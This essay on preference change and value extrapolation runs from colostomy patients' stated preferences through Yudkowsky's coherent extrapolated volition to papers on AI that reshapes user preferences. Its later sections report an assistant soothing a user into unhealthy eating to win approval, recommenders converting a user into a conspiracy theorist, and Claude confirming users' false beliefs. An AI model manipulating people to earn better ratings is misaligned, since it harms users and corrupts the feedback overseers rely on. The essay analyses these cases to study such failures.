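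People can also be satisfied with their condition and still prefer to be without it. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, discuss patients with colostomies, whose bowels empty into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. Their moods were similar to other people's. Researchers asked them to imagine having ten years to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, or 15 per cent. In earlier research, many dialysis patients were willing to give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

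Perhaps the patients were less happy than they claimed. Loewenstein and Ubel describe several attempts to check:

- Researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their clinic. The others thought it was a general survey, so they had no reason to put on a brave face about their illness, but they were just as satisfied with their lives.
- Dialysis patients and healthy people carried handheld computers that asked about their mood at random moments for a week. The differences between the groups were small.
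- People with diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff and a long commute. They used the scale in the same way as healthy people, so they had not simply lowered their standards for a good score.

These patients therefore seem to be truly happy and also to truly want to be rid of their condition. Their satisfaction has adapted, but their preferences have not. They are like a fox who is happy without the grapes but still wants them badly. Loewenstein and Ubel think this is because people care about more than their moods, including what they are able to do.

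The colostomy patients have adapted to their condition and still say they want to be without it. This counts against using people's cheerfulness to show that a condition has no drawbacks for them. It also makes it harder to dismiss deaf people who say they don't want to hear, because adapting to a condition doesn't always make people prefer it. The comparison has limits, because most of the patients remember life before the operation, while many deaf people have never been able to hear.

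Closing off an option seems to affect satisfaction. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Happily Hopeless*, followed 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation. The operation was potentially reversible for 41 of them and permanent for the other 30. Over six months, average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among the permanent patients and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among the others. The two groups had similar symptoms.

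Elster would have expected something like this. But only 33 patients supplied figures at both the start and the end of the study, and the researchers could not assign operations at random. They also left out one item from the usual questionnaire, "If I could live my life over, I would change nothing", because they thought it would mean something unusual to someone with a new disability. That item comes closest to measuring preference, so the results don't show that the permanent patients had stopped wanting their old bodies back.

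### Who is in a position to judge

Outsiders often underestimate how satisfied disabled people are with their lives. Riis, Loewenstein and Baron cite a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39. Hospital staff can make the same mistake about their own patients. According to a summary by the Independent Living Institute, patients with spinal cord injuries rated themselves about as depressed as the general population, but staff consistently thought they were more depressed than that.

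Outsiders may therefore be relying on a false belief when they list a condition as bad because they think the people who have it must be miserable. The condition could still be bad, and colostomy patients would say that theirs is. To find out, we have to ask people what they would prefer as well as how they feel, and be willing to change the list if their answers don't support it.

Even people who have lived both with and without a condition can't settle the matter, because they still have to judge both lives while living one of them. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients, including 100 whose colostomies had since been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than the current patients did, and about as little as 567 members of the public. The researchers suspect that the former patients were relying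 on a theory of how the colostomy had affected them rather than on accurate memories.

Harman (2015) argues in a later paper, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, that it is still generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives. Attachment can distort their judgement, but we can often find out whether it has by asking what the judgement is based on. If a deaf woman tells Stevie's parents that she wouldn't be herself with hearing, she has explained why she is glad to be deaf, but they have learned little about which life would be better for him. If she describes things she can say in sign language but has never managed to put into written English, they have learned something about being deaf. They should put the same question to their hearing friends, who may also say only that they can't imagine being anyone else.

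## Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, and do that. Stevie's parents can ask deaf and hearing adults what they think, but nobody can ask people what they would think after centuries of learning and argument. Such an AI might be able to predict it.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred chose box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what someone wants in this sense their *volition*. The AI would extrapolate everybody's volition on much harder questions and act where people agreed strongly enough. He describes the procedure in eight clauses.

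| Clause | What it means | Whose wishes it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was | Present wishes |
| "thought faster" | Someone with a complicated plan for reaching a banana would find a simpler one after another week's thought | Present wishes |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | The AI allows for the parts of ourselves that we would like to change | Present wishes about ourselves |
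| "had grown up farther together" | The AI predicts how people would influence each other, and may leave out bad influences | The extrapolated people's, about which influences to leave out |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Where people's future decisions are unpredictable, the AI leaves their options open | The decisions people go on to make |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people may counter a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent | The extrapolated people's |
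| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | The AI counts only those desires that we would want it to count | Mostly the extrapolated people's |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure may rewrite or replace itself | The extrapolated people's |

The clause about the people we wish we were starts from what people want now. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve and has talked himself into believing that reason. But Fred himself already believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody. Yudkowsky argues that if a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, helping with the murder would not be helping Fred.

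It is less clear who "we" are when the AI extrapolates us "as we wish". Yudkowsky has the AI decide early on which of Fred's desires to include, so the word could mean people as they are now. But he says the clause requires the procedure to be consistent under reflection. Most people today have no opinion about how to design such a procedure, so the AI would have to ask the people it had extrapolated, and switch to a different procedure if they wanted one. Yudkowsky regards his own version only as a starting point, which has to be good enough to find something better.

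### When the extrapolation approves of itself

Letting the extrapolated people revise the procedure is useful if they can recognize its mistakes, but they may not be able to if the mistake lies in how it extrapolates them. Suppose a flaw makes everyone it extrapolates devoted to the founder of Tom's sect. When the AI asks these people which desires to include and which procedure they want, they will include devotion, leave out doubt, and choose a procedure that keeps people devoted. The AI would be following their sincere wishes, but their approval would be no more useful than in any other case of what Carlsmith calls cheap self-ratification.

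Yudkowsky knows that some definitions of this kind are circular. You can't ask what you would mean by "flongy" if you were flongier, but you can ask what you would mean by wisdom if you knew more, then ask that wiser self the same question, and so on, keeping track of how far you have come. He compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of your current self. The process has a definite starting point, but there is no guarantee that every step is an improvement.

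He also expects extrapolated wishes to provide a safeguard. If people wouldn't want the AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, it replaces itself with something they do want, or shuts down. If they would "predictably scream later", the rules change now. This should work for changes that people come to regret, but not for changes that make them devoted to the founder, because they will not object afterward.

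Thomas Cederborg, in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that requiring the result to approve of the procedure could favour bad results. He imagines Dave, a mind that approves of an extrapolation if and only if it produces Dave. Suppose there are ten ways to extrapolate Fred. Nine produce careful people who each find some fault in how they were made, and the tenth produces Dave. Only Dave passes the test, so he would represent Fred, and the nine careful versions would be rejected for being honest about the procedure's faults.

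### Why bad endpoints are stable

Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, as long as we end up in a "Nice Place to Live". In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why we might not. His argument applies to anyone who revises their moral views until they are consistent:

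1. The process starts with a person's values and intuitions, and changes them to remove conflicts.
2. It stops when the resulting morality no longer wants to change.
3. This stopping rule doesn't mention the starting values. They go into the process, but nothing compares the result with them.
4. Any long process contains errors, and an error that drops a value makes the remaining values easier to reconcile. The lost value is unlikely to return.
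5. So a process that has gone wrong can stop at a bad endpoint and stay there, just as it would at a good one.

In Armstrong's example, somebody believes both that cultures should survive and that individuals should be free. Balancing the two is complicated, and dropping one would make things much easier. Even a small risk of losing a value adds up over many revisions. If each of 1,000 revisions has a one in 1,000 chance of permanently removing a particular value, that value has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

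One commenter objected that nobody proposes consistency as the whole aim, only as a necessary condition that many possible sets of goals fail to meet. This is fair to Yudkowsky, who has other safeguards, but those safeguards must then exclude endpoints that are stable and terrible. Another commenter asked why consistency should be necessary at all, since humans manage without it. The reply was that an AI could change itself far more effectively than we can, so a morality with unresolved conflicts might not last.

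Others wanted the process to continue indefinitely. Human values have always changed with people's circumstances, so perhaps we should decide what kind of change we want instead of looking for a final state. This would remove the stopping rule, but values could still be lost, because a society that has forgotten why freedom mattered may keep changing forever without recovering it.

A more hopeful suggestion was that a morality that has lost a value is inconsistent with the earlier one, so the process could detect the loss and repair it. To do this, the AI would have to keep the original values for comparison, and one participant suggested keeping an earlier version as a reference. But if the two versions disagree, somebody has to decide which is right, and each version's values will support that version.

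Armstrong had also suggested counting the endpoints. If ten trillion moral starting points all led to one of a thousand endpoints, he thought the process would clearly be flawed, because it would determine the outcome more than the starting values did. A commenter replied that there might be far fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points. The commenter seems right that a small number of endpoints doesn't by itself show a flaw. People might converge because they had found good reasons, which would be reassuring, but it would be alarming if they converged because complicated values kept getting lost.

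### Gandhi and the pills

People often protect their values by considering what would happen if those values changed. In a thought experiment popular among writers on AI, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows that people would if he took it. It makes no difference to him that he would later be glad he had taken the pill.

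Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) makes the offer more tempting. Each pill reduces Gandhi's reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent and comes with $1 million, which he could give to charity. Gandhi might sensibly decide to stop after five pills, but a Gandhi with only 95 per cent of his original reluctance will then decide whether to take a sixth. If he is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous each time, he will keep taking pills until he is killing indiscriminately.

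This can happen without anybody making a mistake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are four stronger pills and that each payment lets a charity save 300 lives. The original Gandhi thinks he would have to save 100 lives to make up for killing one person, and each pill lowers this figure by 25.

| Pill | Extra people he will kill | Lives he thinks make up for one killing | His verdict on this pill | The original Gandhi's verdict on all the pills so far |
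|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 300 − 200 = +100 | 300 − 200 = +100 |
| 2 | 3 | 75 | 300 − 225 = +75 | 600 − 500 = +100 |
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 300 − 250 = +50 | 900 − 1,000 = −100 |
| 4 | 11 | 25 | 300 − 275 = +25 | 1,200 − 2,100 = −900 |

Each successive Gandhi approves of taking the next pill, but the original Gandhi would be appalled at taking all four. If he can't stop his later selves from continuing, he should refuse even the first pill, though it would be worth taking on its own. Alexander suggests that he could swear to stop at a certain point, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he goes further. The later Gandhi would still want to move the limit, so the friend must not take instructions from him.

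The weakness of changing a person's values in "little baby steps" is that nobody has to approve of the overall change. Armstrong makes the same distinction in *Integral vs differential ethics, continued* (2015), calling judgment of each step *differential* reasoning and judgment of the overall result *integral* reasoning. Someone who reasons integrally may reject a seemingly acceptable step purely because of where the series leads.

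A commenter objected that if the steps look good and the result looks bad, we have probably miscalculated and ought to find the error before rejecting anything. That is good advice when one person judges both the steps and the result with the same values. In Gandhi's case, there is no error to find, because the verdicts differ only because the pills have changed the values he judges by.

### A veto for the starting self

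Nobody would need to bribe people during an extrapolation. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines going astray through his own wish to be more altruistic:

- Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more.
- Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans, and more altruistic towards animals.
- Armstrong 3 sees no reason to favour humans, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
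- Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define, and extends his concern to all living things.
- Armstrong 5 can't draw a clear line around life either, because of cases like viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
- Armstrong 6 sees beauty in everything, so he values everything.
- Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the objects that remain.

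Yudkowsky replied by imagining an AI that accepts Armstrong's story as an example of what not to do, and then asks Armstrong to identify the first forbidden step and give a general rule against it. Readers disagreed about the step. One chose the first, and another chose the last because the earlier ones at least had reasons. A third thought that a more intelligent Armstrong would have noticed that "value everything worthwhile" is circular. Armstrong answered that the story was only an illustration and that readers could substitute their own.

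Armstrong doesn't look for the faulty step. He wants his initial values to take priority whenever they conflict badly with the later ones. He gives no weight to the fact that Armstrong 7 developed out of him, since torture could also make him accept any values. A veto for the starting self is an independent constraint because it depends on what the person endorsed before the change and ignores what the changed person thinks. It would block Armstrong 7, the last two of Gandhi's pills and Mara's devotion drug.

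It would also stop some people from improving. As one commenter pointed out, a profound racist would veto any version of himself that wasn't racist, even if that version had changed its views by learning more and reasoning better. Lukas Gloor, another commenter, was reminded of an eighteenth-century man who rejects rights for black people because the same argument would lead to rights for women. Gloor thinks Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the result until he has gone through all the arguments for it.

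But a person who has gone through the arguments may no longer be the person whose veto we wanted. Another reader proposed an imaginary debate between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7, with the extrapolation counting only if Armstrong 1 is convinced. Somebody asked how the AI would tell whether Armstrong 1 had been persuaded or hypnotized, since Armstrong 7 might consider hypnosis an ethical way to communicate. The reader then ruled out any method that the other side, knowing all the facts, would regard as unfair, and accepted that some racists might never be convinced. This rule gives Armstrong 1 more protection than a vote at the end would, but a person with odd views about fairness could still use it to avoid every good argument.

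The commenter who raised the case of the racist suggested allowing only two or three steps between a person and their extrapolated self. This works only if the starting self keeps control of the limit, because the extrapolated self could change it. In the example with four pills, a limit of two would suit the original Gandhi, but the Gandhi who had taken two pills would raise it.

### Distance, spread and the Last Judge

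Yudkowsky has a more flexible way of keeping the extrapolation close to its starting point. He calls the *distance* short if you would readily agree with your extrapolated wish once somebody explained it, medium if you would need a long education before it became obvious in retrospect, and long if you would find it incomprehensible. *Spread* measures how unpredictable the extrapolation is. The AI should be slower to act on wishes with more distance or spread, but still listen to warnings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

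Both measures constrain the extrapolation regardless of whether the extrapolated person approves. Measuring spread would expose a process whose outcome depends on accidents, such as which book somebody reads first, but not a drug that makes everyone devoted to the same founder, because that result is predictable. Limiting spread could also hold back good changes if people might improve in several different ways.

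The distance rule would catch an unexplained passion for cheesecake, but it may miss a successful conversion. After enough argument in the right surroundings, a convert can find the founder's greatness obvious in retrospect, which fits Yudkowsky's definition of a medium distance. Armstrong 1 can also follow all the reasons that lead to Armstrong 7, so he finds the result outrageous but not incomprehensible. The rule would also delay any real moral discovery that we can't yet understand. And because it discounts warnings less, corrupted future selves could still prevent a lot, perhaps by warning us not to damage any rocks.

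These rules may not last. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky worries that they would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt, and says he would include them only if they didn't hinder its replacement. The extrapolated people could then remove the rules meant to protect us from them.

Yudkowsky also considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge is an independent check as long as they are an actual person of today. They should be able to recognize a universe of paperclips or Armstrong 7's lifeless museum as bad, but might also reject real progress. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have begun to doubt whether slavery should end. He is sure that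 something about a good future would horrify us too.

The judge can stop the AI but can't steer it. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts at defining the procedure, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits. With unlimited attempts, they could keep rejecting outcomes until they got the one they wanted.

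A judge will also miss some bad outcomes. Participants in the discussion of Armstrong's schema worried about "siren worlds", futures that look wonderful from outside but are terribly wrong in some way. An AI that chose which features to describe could make such a world sound very attractive without lying. Giving the judge more knowledge and intelligence is a natural response, but it would require extrapolating the judge. Cederborg imagines an extrapolation that goes slightly wrong and produces a mind that knows it isn't based on a human. This mind can see that the AI's goal is bad, but it lets the AI proceed because it feels too uncomfortable about interfering in human affairs, a discomfort that the person it was supposed to represent would not have felt.

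### Armstrong's four remedies

Armstrong lists four broad ways to avoid a bad endpoint. They differ a good deal in what they would prevent.

| Remedy | Is it an independent constraint? | What it would catch | What growth it would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make fewer errors | No, it only makes the process more reliable | Values lost by accident | None |
| Specify most of the right values in advance | Yes, a content constraint | Any result that violates those values | The discovery that some of them were wrong |
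| Stay close to the starting point | Yes, a limit on how much may change | Any drastic change for the worse | Any drastic change for the better |
| Learn what bad endpoints have in common, and avoid those features | Yes, usually a content constraint | Bad results with the known features | Good results that happen to share them |

Making fewer errors is the only remedy with no obvious drawback, but it may not be enough. Gandhi's calculations are all correct, and a sufficiently ingenious Armstrong might reach the conclusion about rocks without a clear mistake in logic.

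Yudkowsky rejects writing the right values into an AI in advance. When a reader worried that most of humanity might vote to oppress the rest, he agreed that his procedure allowed it but refused to add a bill of rights. If he wrote down ten rights, he said, he would get at least three wrong. He imagines al-Qaeda members who are building an AI and sincerely fear making a mistake. He would advise them not to write in their own principles, and he follows the same advice himself. The mother-in-law who thought it just for wives to go hungry would also have written in the wrong values.

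He adds that if we tamper with CEV to guarantee the right result, we may as well abandon it. We faced a similar dilemma over the deferential wife, but here we can take a middle position. We might be sure that a few results are terrible, such as the destruction of all life, and still want help with everything else. A short list of prohibitions could rule out those results and leave the rest to the extrapolation, though it would prevent only the disasters we had thought of.

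One way to guard against disasters nobody has thought of is to look for features of bad endpoints. A reader suggested that resolving conflicts should never make a morality simpler, and Armstrong replied that he had once proposed something similar, requiring the result to be about as complex as human values. This would exclude an AI that cared only about paperclips and help prevent values from being lost unnoticed. But another reader pointed out that replacing separate moral rules for each race with one rule for everybody also makes a morality simpler. The test would count against that improvement, and it could also approve a sect's morality if the sect's rules were elaborate enough.

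### Yudkowsky's later account

Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. It advises against giving this goal to the first very powerful AI and recommends a more limited task instead. It describes extrapolation as giving people more knowledge, more arguments to consider, and greater self-knowledge and self-control. It also acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which part of a person should control the others.

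The article treats the Last Judge as a trade-off between safety and the temptation to overrule the result. If ancient Greeks had built an AI and looked at the future it predicted, they would have been dismayed to find no glorious deaths in battle, and might have overruled it. If they had refused to look, a programming error might have turned their world into paperclips. A possible compromise is to let a single volunteer look and answer yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The programmers would then learn nothing they could use to adjust the result.

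The proposal also adds a check in case most people are selfish even after extrapolation and would happily allow slavery as long as they were the owners. The AI would extrapolate the project's contributors and let them accept or reject what humanity as a whole had chosen. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would use unchecked power without caring about anyone else.

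Leaving these parts out is a small content constraint that applies only as a fallback. The article defends it by saying that people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others can't complain when others exclude them. The contributors' vote is less independent than it looks, because the voters are themselves products of extrapolation. If a flaw in the extrapolation made everyone devoted to the founder, the contributors would be too, and would vote yes.

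Cederborg criticized a method of combining people's wishes through bargaining, in which a randomly chosen person takes control if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1 per cent of people would use that control to create a hell 100 times as bad as the best future is good. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, as much as the best future is worth, so everyone else might have to give in to almost any demand they made. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the method, and added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

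The moral theory behind the proposal gives a more direct answer to Gandhi's pill. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, what is right for a person to do depends on the result of extrapolating the mind they have now. A pill that made you approve of murder would not make murder right, just as a pill that changed how many apples you thought were on a table would not change the number of apples. After taking the pill, Gandhi would want something other than what is right.

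This gives the changed Gandhi no authority over the question, but it leaves open how to extrapolate the original one. The AI still has to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a spinning pattern that hacks the brain. The theory does this using conditions that the person would endorse, so it again relies on predicting someone's approval.

Starting from the present mind also protects whatever is already in it. Some people worry about what a ruthless leader would want after extrapolation. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that dictators and scammers aren't so bad at reflecting that it would be better to extrapolate a random non-human mammal, though it allows that humans might still diverge radically from one another. Tom isn't ruthless, but he checks every new idea against the founder's writings. Learning more, or growing up "farther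 together" with people outside the sect, might change his mind. If so, and somebody showed him the result today, he would probably refuse it for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill.

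## AI systems that change the preferences they are judged by

Chatbots and recommendation systems already influence what people want, and their developers train them on people's approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries turns out to satisfy her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

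Mara's devotion drug also led her to approve, but its chemist could have made it without caring whether she did. Alice's assistant learned its behaviour because its training rewarded her later approval. Such training reinforces whatever makes people approve, including changing the people themselves.

### A reward that changes with the person

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state *s* and the AI takes an action *a*. The world moves to a new state *s*′, with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*, and the AI receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The function *R* stays the same throughout, as if the user's preferences never changed.

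Carroll and colleagues add the user's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything that affects how the user rates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, *s*
- a set of cognitive states, θ
- a set of actions, *a*
- the probability of each new pair (*s*′, θ′), given *s*, θ and *a*
- a reward *R*(θ, *s*, *a*, *s*′) for each cognitive state, which is how a person in state θ would rate that step

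The AI's actions can now change θ, and two versions of the same person can rate the same step differently. Anyone training the AI must first decide which versions' ratings to add up.

In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing leaves him as he is or, if he has already become one, returns him to normal. The two versions of Bob rate each step as follows.

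| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose that the system runs for three steps, and either shows him conspiracy theories every time or never does.

| Whose ratings count | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
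| Bob at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

If each step's score is Bob's rating at the time, converting him lowers the total by 100 at first, but later gains make up for this by the third step. If only the final Bob's ratings count, the system should convert him even if it runs for a single step, because the converted Bob rates his own conversion at +100.

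Carroll and colleagues think both kinds of scoring resemble methods already in use. Recommendation systems often learn from what people click on at the time, which is like asking Bob at each step. Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers after reading them. This is more like asking Bob at the end, because an answer may already have flattered or misled the person judging it.

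Changing the example's numbers wouldn't resolve the conflict between the two Bobs. If Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should rate the first step at −1,000,000, but the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to match. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end. Adding up the ratings also assumes that 100 units mean the same to both Bobs, which is as controversial here as it was when Elster's cardinal utilitarian compared generations.

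### Eight ways to score the AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI might pursue when preferences can change. The third column applies when Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist and the system runs for at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converted | Favours making people easier to please |
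| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted | Ignores what earlier selves wanted |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Can lock in the preferences they started with |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had at each step without the AI | Left alone | Gives up on helping them improve any further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but their preferences must develop as they would have without the AI | Left alone | Forbids good influence as well as bad |
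| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Left alone | Prevents the AI from planning ahead |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person's | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version's, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Left alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Relying on initial ratings protects Bob but would harm Derek, another character in the paper, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. An AI that maximized his initial ratings would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to hate it. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the AI, Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet.

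Making the AI plan only one step ahead removes its incentive to convert Bob, because the benefit comes later. But it would also make clickbait more attractive. Misleading headlines get more clicks today but lose readers' trust over time, and only a system that plans further ahead takes that loss into account. Planning further ahead also gives a system time to benefit from changing people, so no choice of time span prevents every kind of bad influence.

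Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It allows the AI to influence someone only if every possible version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Bob's original self rates inaction highest, so his objection alone rules out every other policy. This is the right result for Bob, but a good teacher or therapist might fail the same test. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, we may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

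A second example, with the same ratings as Bob's, shows why a better formula may not help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. After exercising, she rates nudges at +100, even for times when she is tired, and being left alone at −100. Many people will think that the AI should nudge Diana but should not convert Bob. Any rule that uses only the ratings has to treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

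The model could include more detail, such as whether Diana asked for a trainer or whether the conspiracy theories are true. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant about every kind of influence. Bob's later approval looks just like Diana's, and the details that separate the two cases are familiar. Diana's request would be prior endorsement, and the falsehood of what Bob learns is a fact about how his preference arose.

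### What users approve of

Bob's numbers are invented, but there is some evidence about how people rate conversations in which an AI may have misled them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at three ways that using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might leave people worse at living by their own values. Claude might confirm false beliefs. It might make people's moral judgements for them, for example by declaring a partner "toxic" and telling the user to leave. Or people might let it write their personal messages and make important decisions for them.

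The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, they compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average.

| | Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
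|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

After Claude agreed with their suspicions, some users came to believe that the police were watching them or that a dead person was stalking them. They ended relationships and prepared public announcements, and most said they still held these beliefs and did not express regret. Others sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted. They regretted it at once, and some said, "It wasn't me."

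The researchers usually can't observe a user's values, so they relied partly on expressions of regret to identify cases where an AI had interfered with them. People who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly, so the low ratings in the table are weak evidence that people object to such interference. Someone who had adopted Claude's values and was happy with them would probably not appear in that column. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of distorted value judgements among the 1.5 million conversations, but warn that their method would miss people who hadn't noticed a change.

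The high ratings are also hard to interpret, because they apply to whole conversations, only some users leave them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Some users may want to hand over a decision, and may be right to. Still, the study shows that a developer couldn't rely on users' ratings to expose false beliefs, because the people who adopted such beliefs gave unusually high ratings.

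It is less clear whether current training makes the problem worse. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw Claude into taking over a user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that a standard preference model scored highest barely changed the share of bad answers. That model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a model trained only on thumbs-up ratings might do worse.

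These data can't show that Claude caused the beliefs, since people who already suspect a conspiracy may be more likely to ask about it. But Sharma and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cheng and others that found that discussing a real conflict with a flattering AI made people less willing to repair the relationship.

### Change without any persuasion

People change their minds even when nobody is trying to persuade them, so a developer who checks for influence by looking for changes in a user's judgements over time may mistake ordinary changes of mind for influence. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many children they had and how many years of life they stood to gain. Each session had 60 choices, six of which came up twice in every session.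 The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

When the same choice came up again, people changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some also seemed to change how they decided. One group relied on fewer and fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered most to them. An AI should probably ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had worked out what mattered, but their choices look the same either way.

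This is a problem for any objective that relies on how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI, because some of that development may be due to fatigue. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. Harman gave similar advice about parents and disabled people who say they are glad of how things turned out. Asking for reasons would help identify people who were merely tired, but it would help less with someone like Tom, who learned his reasons from the same sect that taught him what to want.

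### Norms and limits

The AI's purpose might distinguish Bob from Diana even if people's ratings can't. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. For example, a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would.

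This would explain why many of us judge the two cases differently. People hire a personal trainer to push them when they are tired, but they don't use a recommendation system to change how they see the world. The standard for each role is an independent constraint, but how good it is depends on the values of the people who agree on it. In the village where wives go hungry, people might agree that a good household assistant should remind wives to eat last.

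Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper without experiments, build directly on Carroll and colleagues' model. They accept that AI systems will influence people and propose five limits on how:

- *Inner coherence*: the AI should not create too much conflict between someone's short-term wants and their goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end, the person should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
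- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences should stay fairly close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors that affect what the person wants should not be expected to grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

A contented conspiracy theorist could pass the first two. The second is just later endorsement, and the first may even favour a thorough conversion, because a convert whose wants and values all agree has no inner conflict. Epistemic integrity would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, but not someone whom an AI gradually persuaded to care only about money without telling them anything untrue. Protecting that person would require bounded influence.

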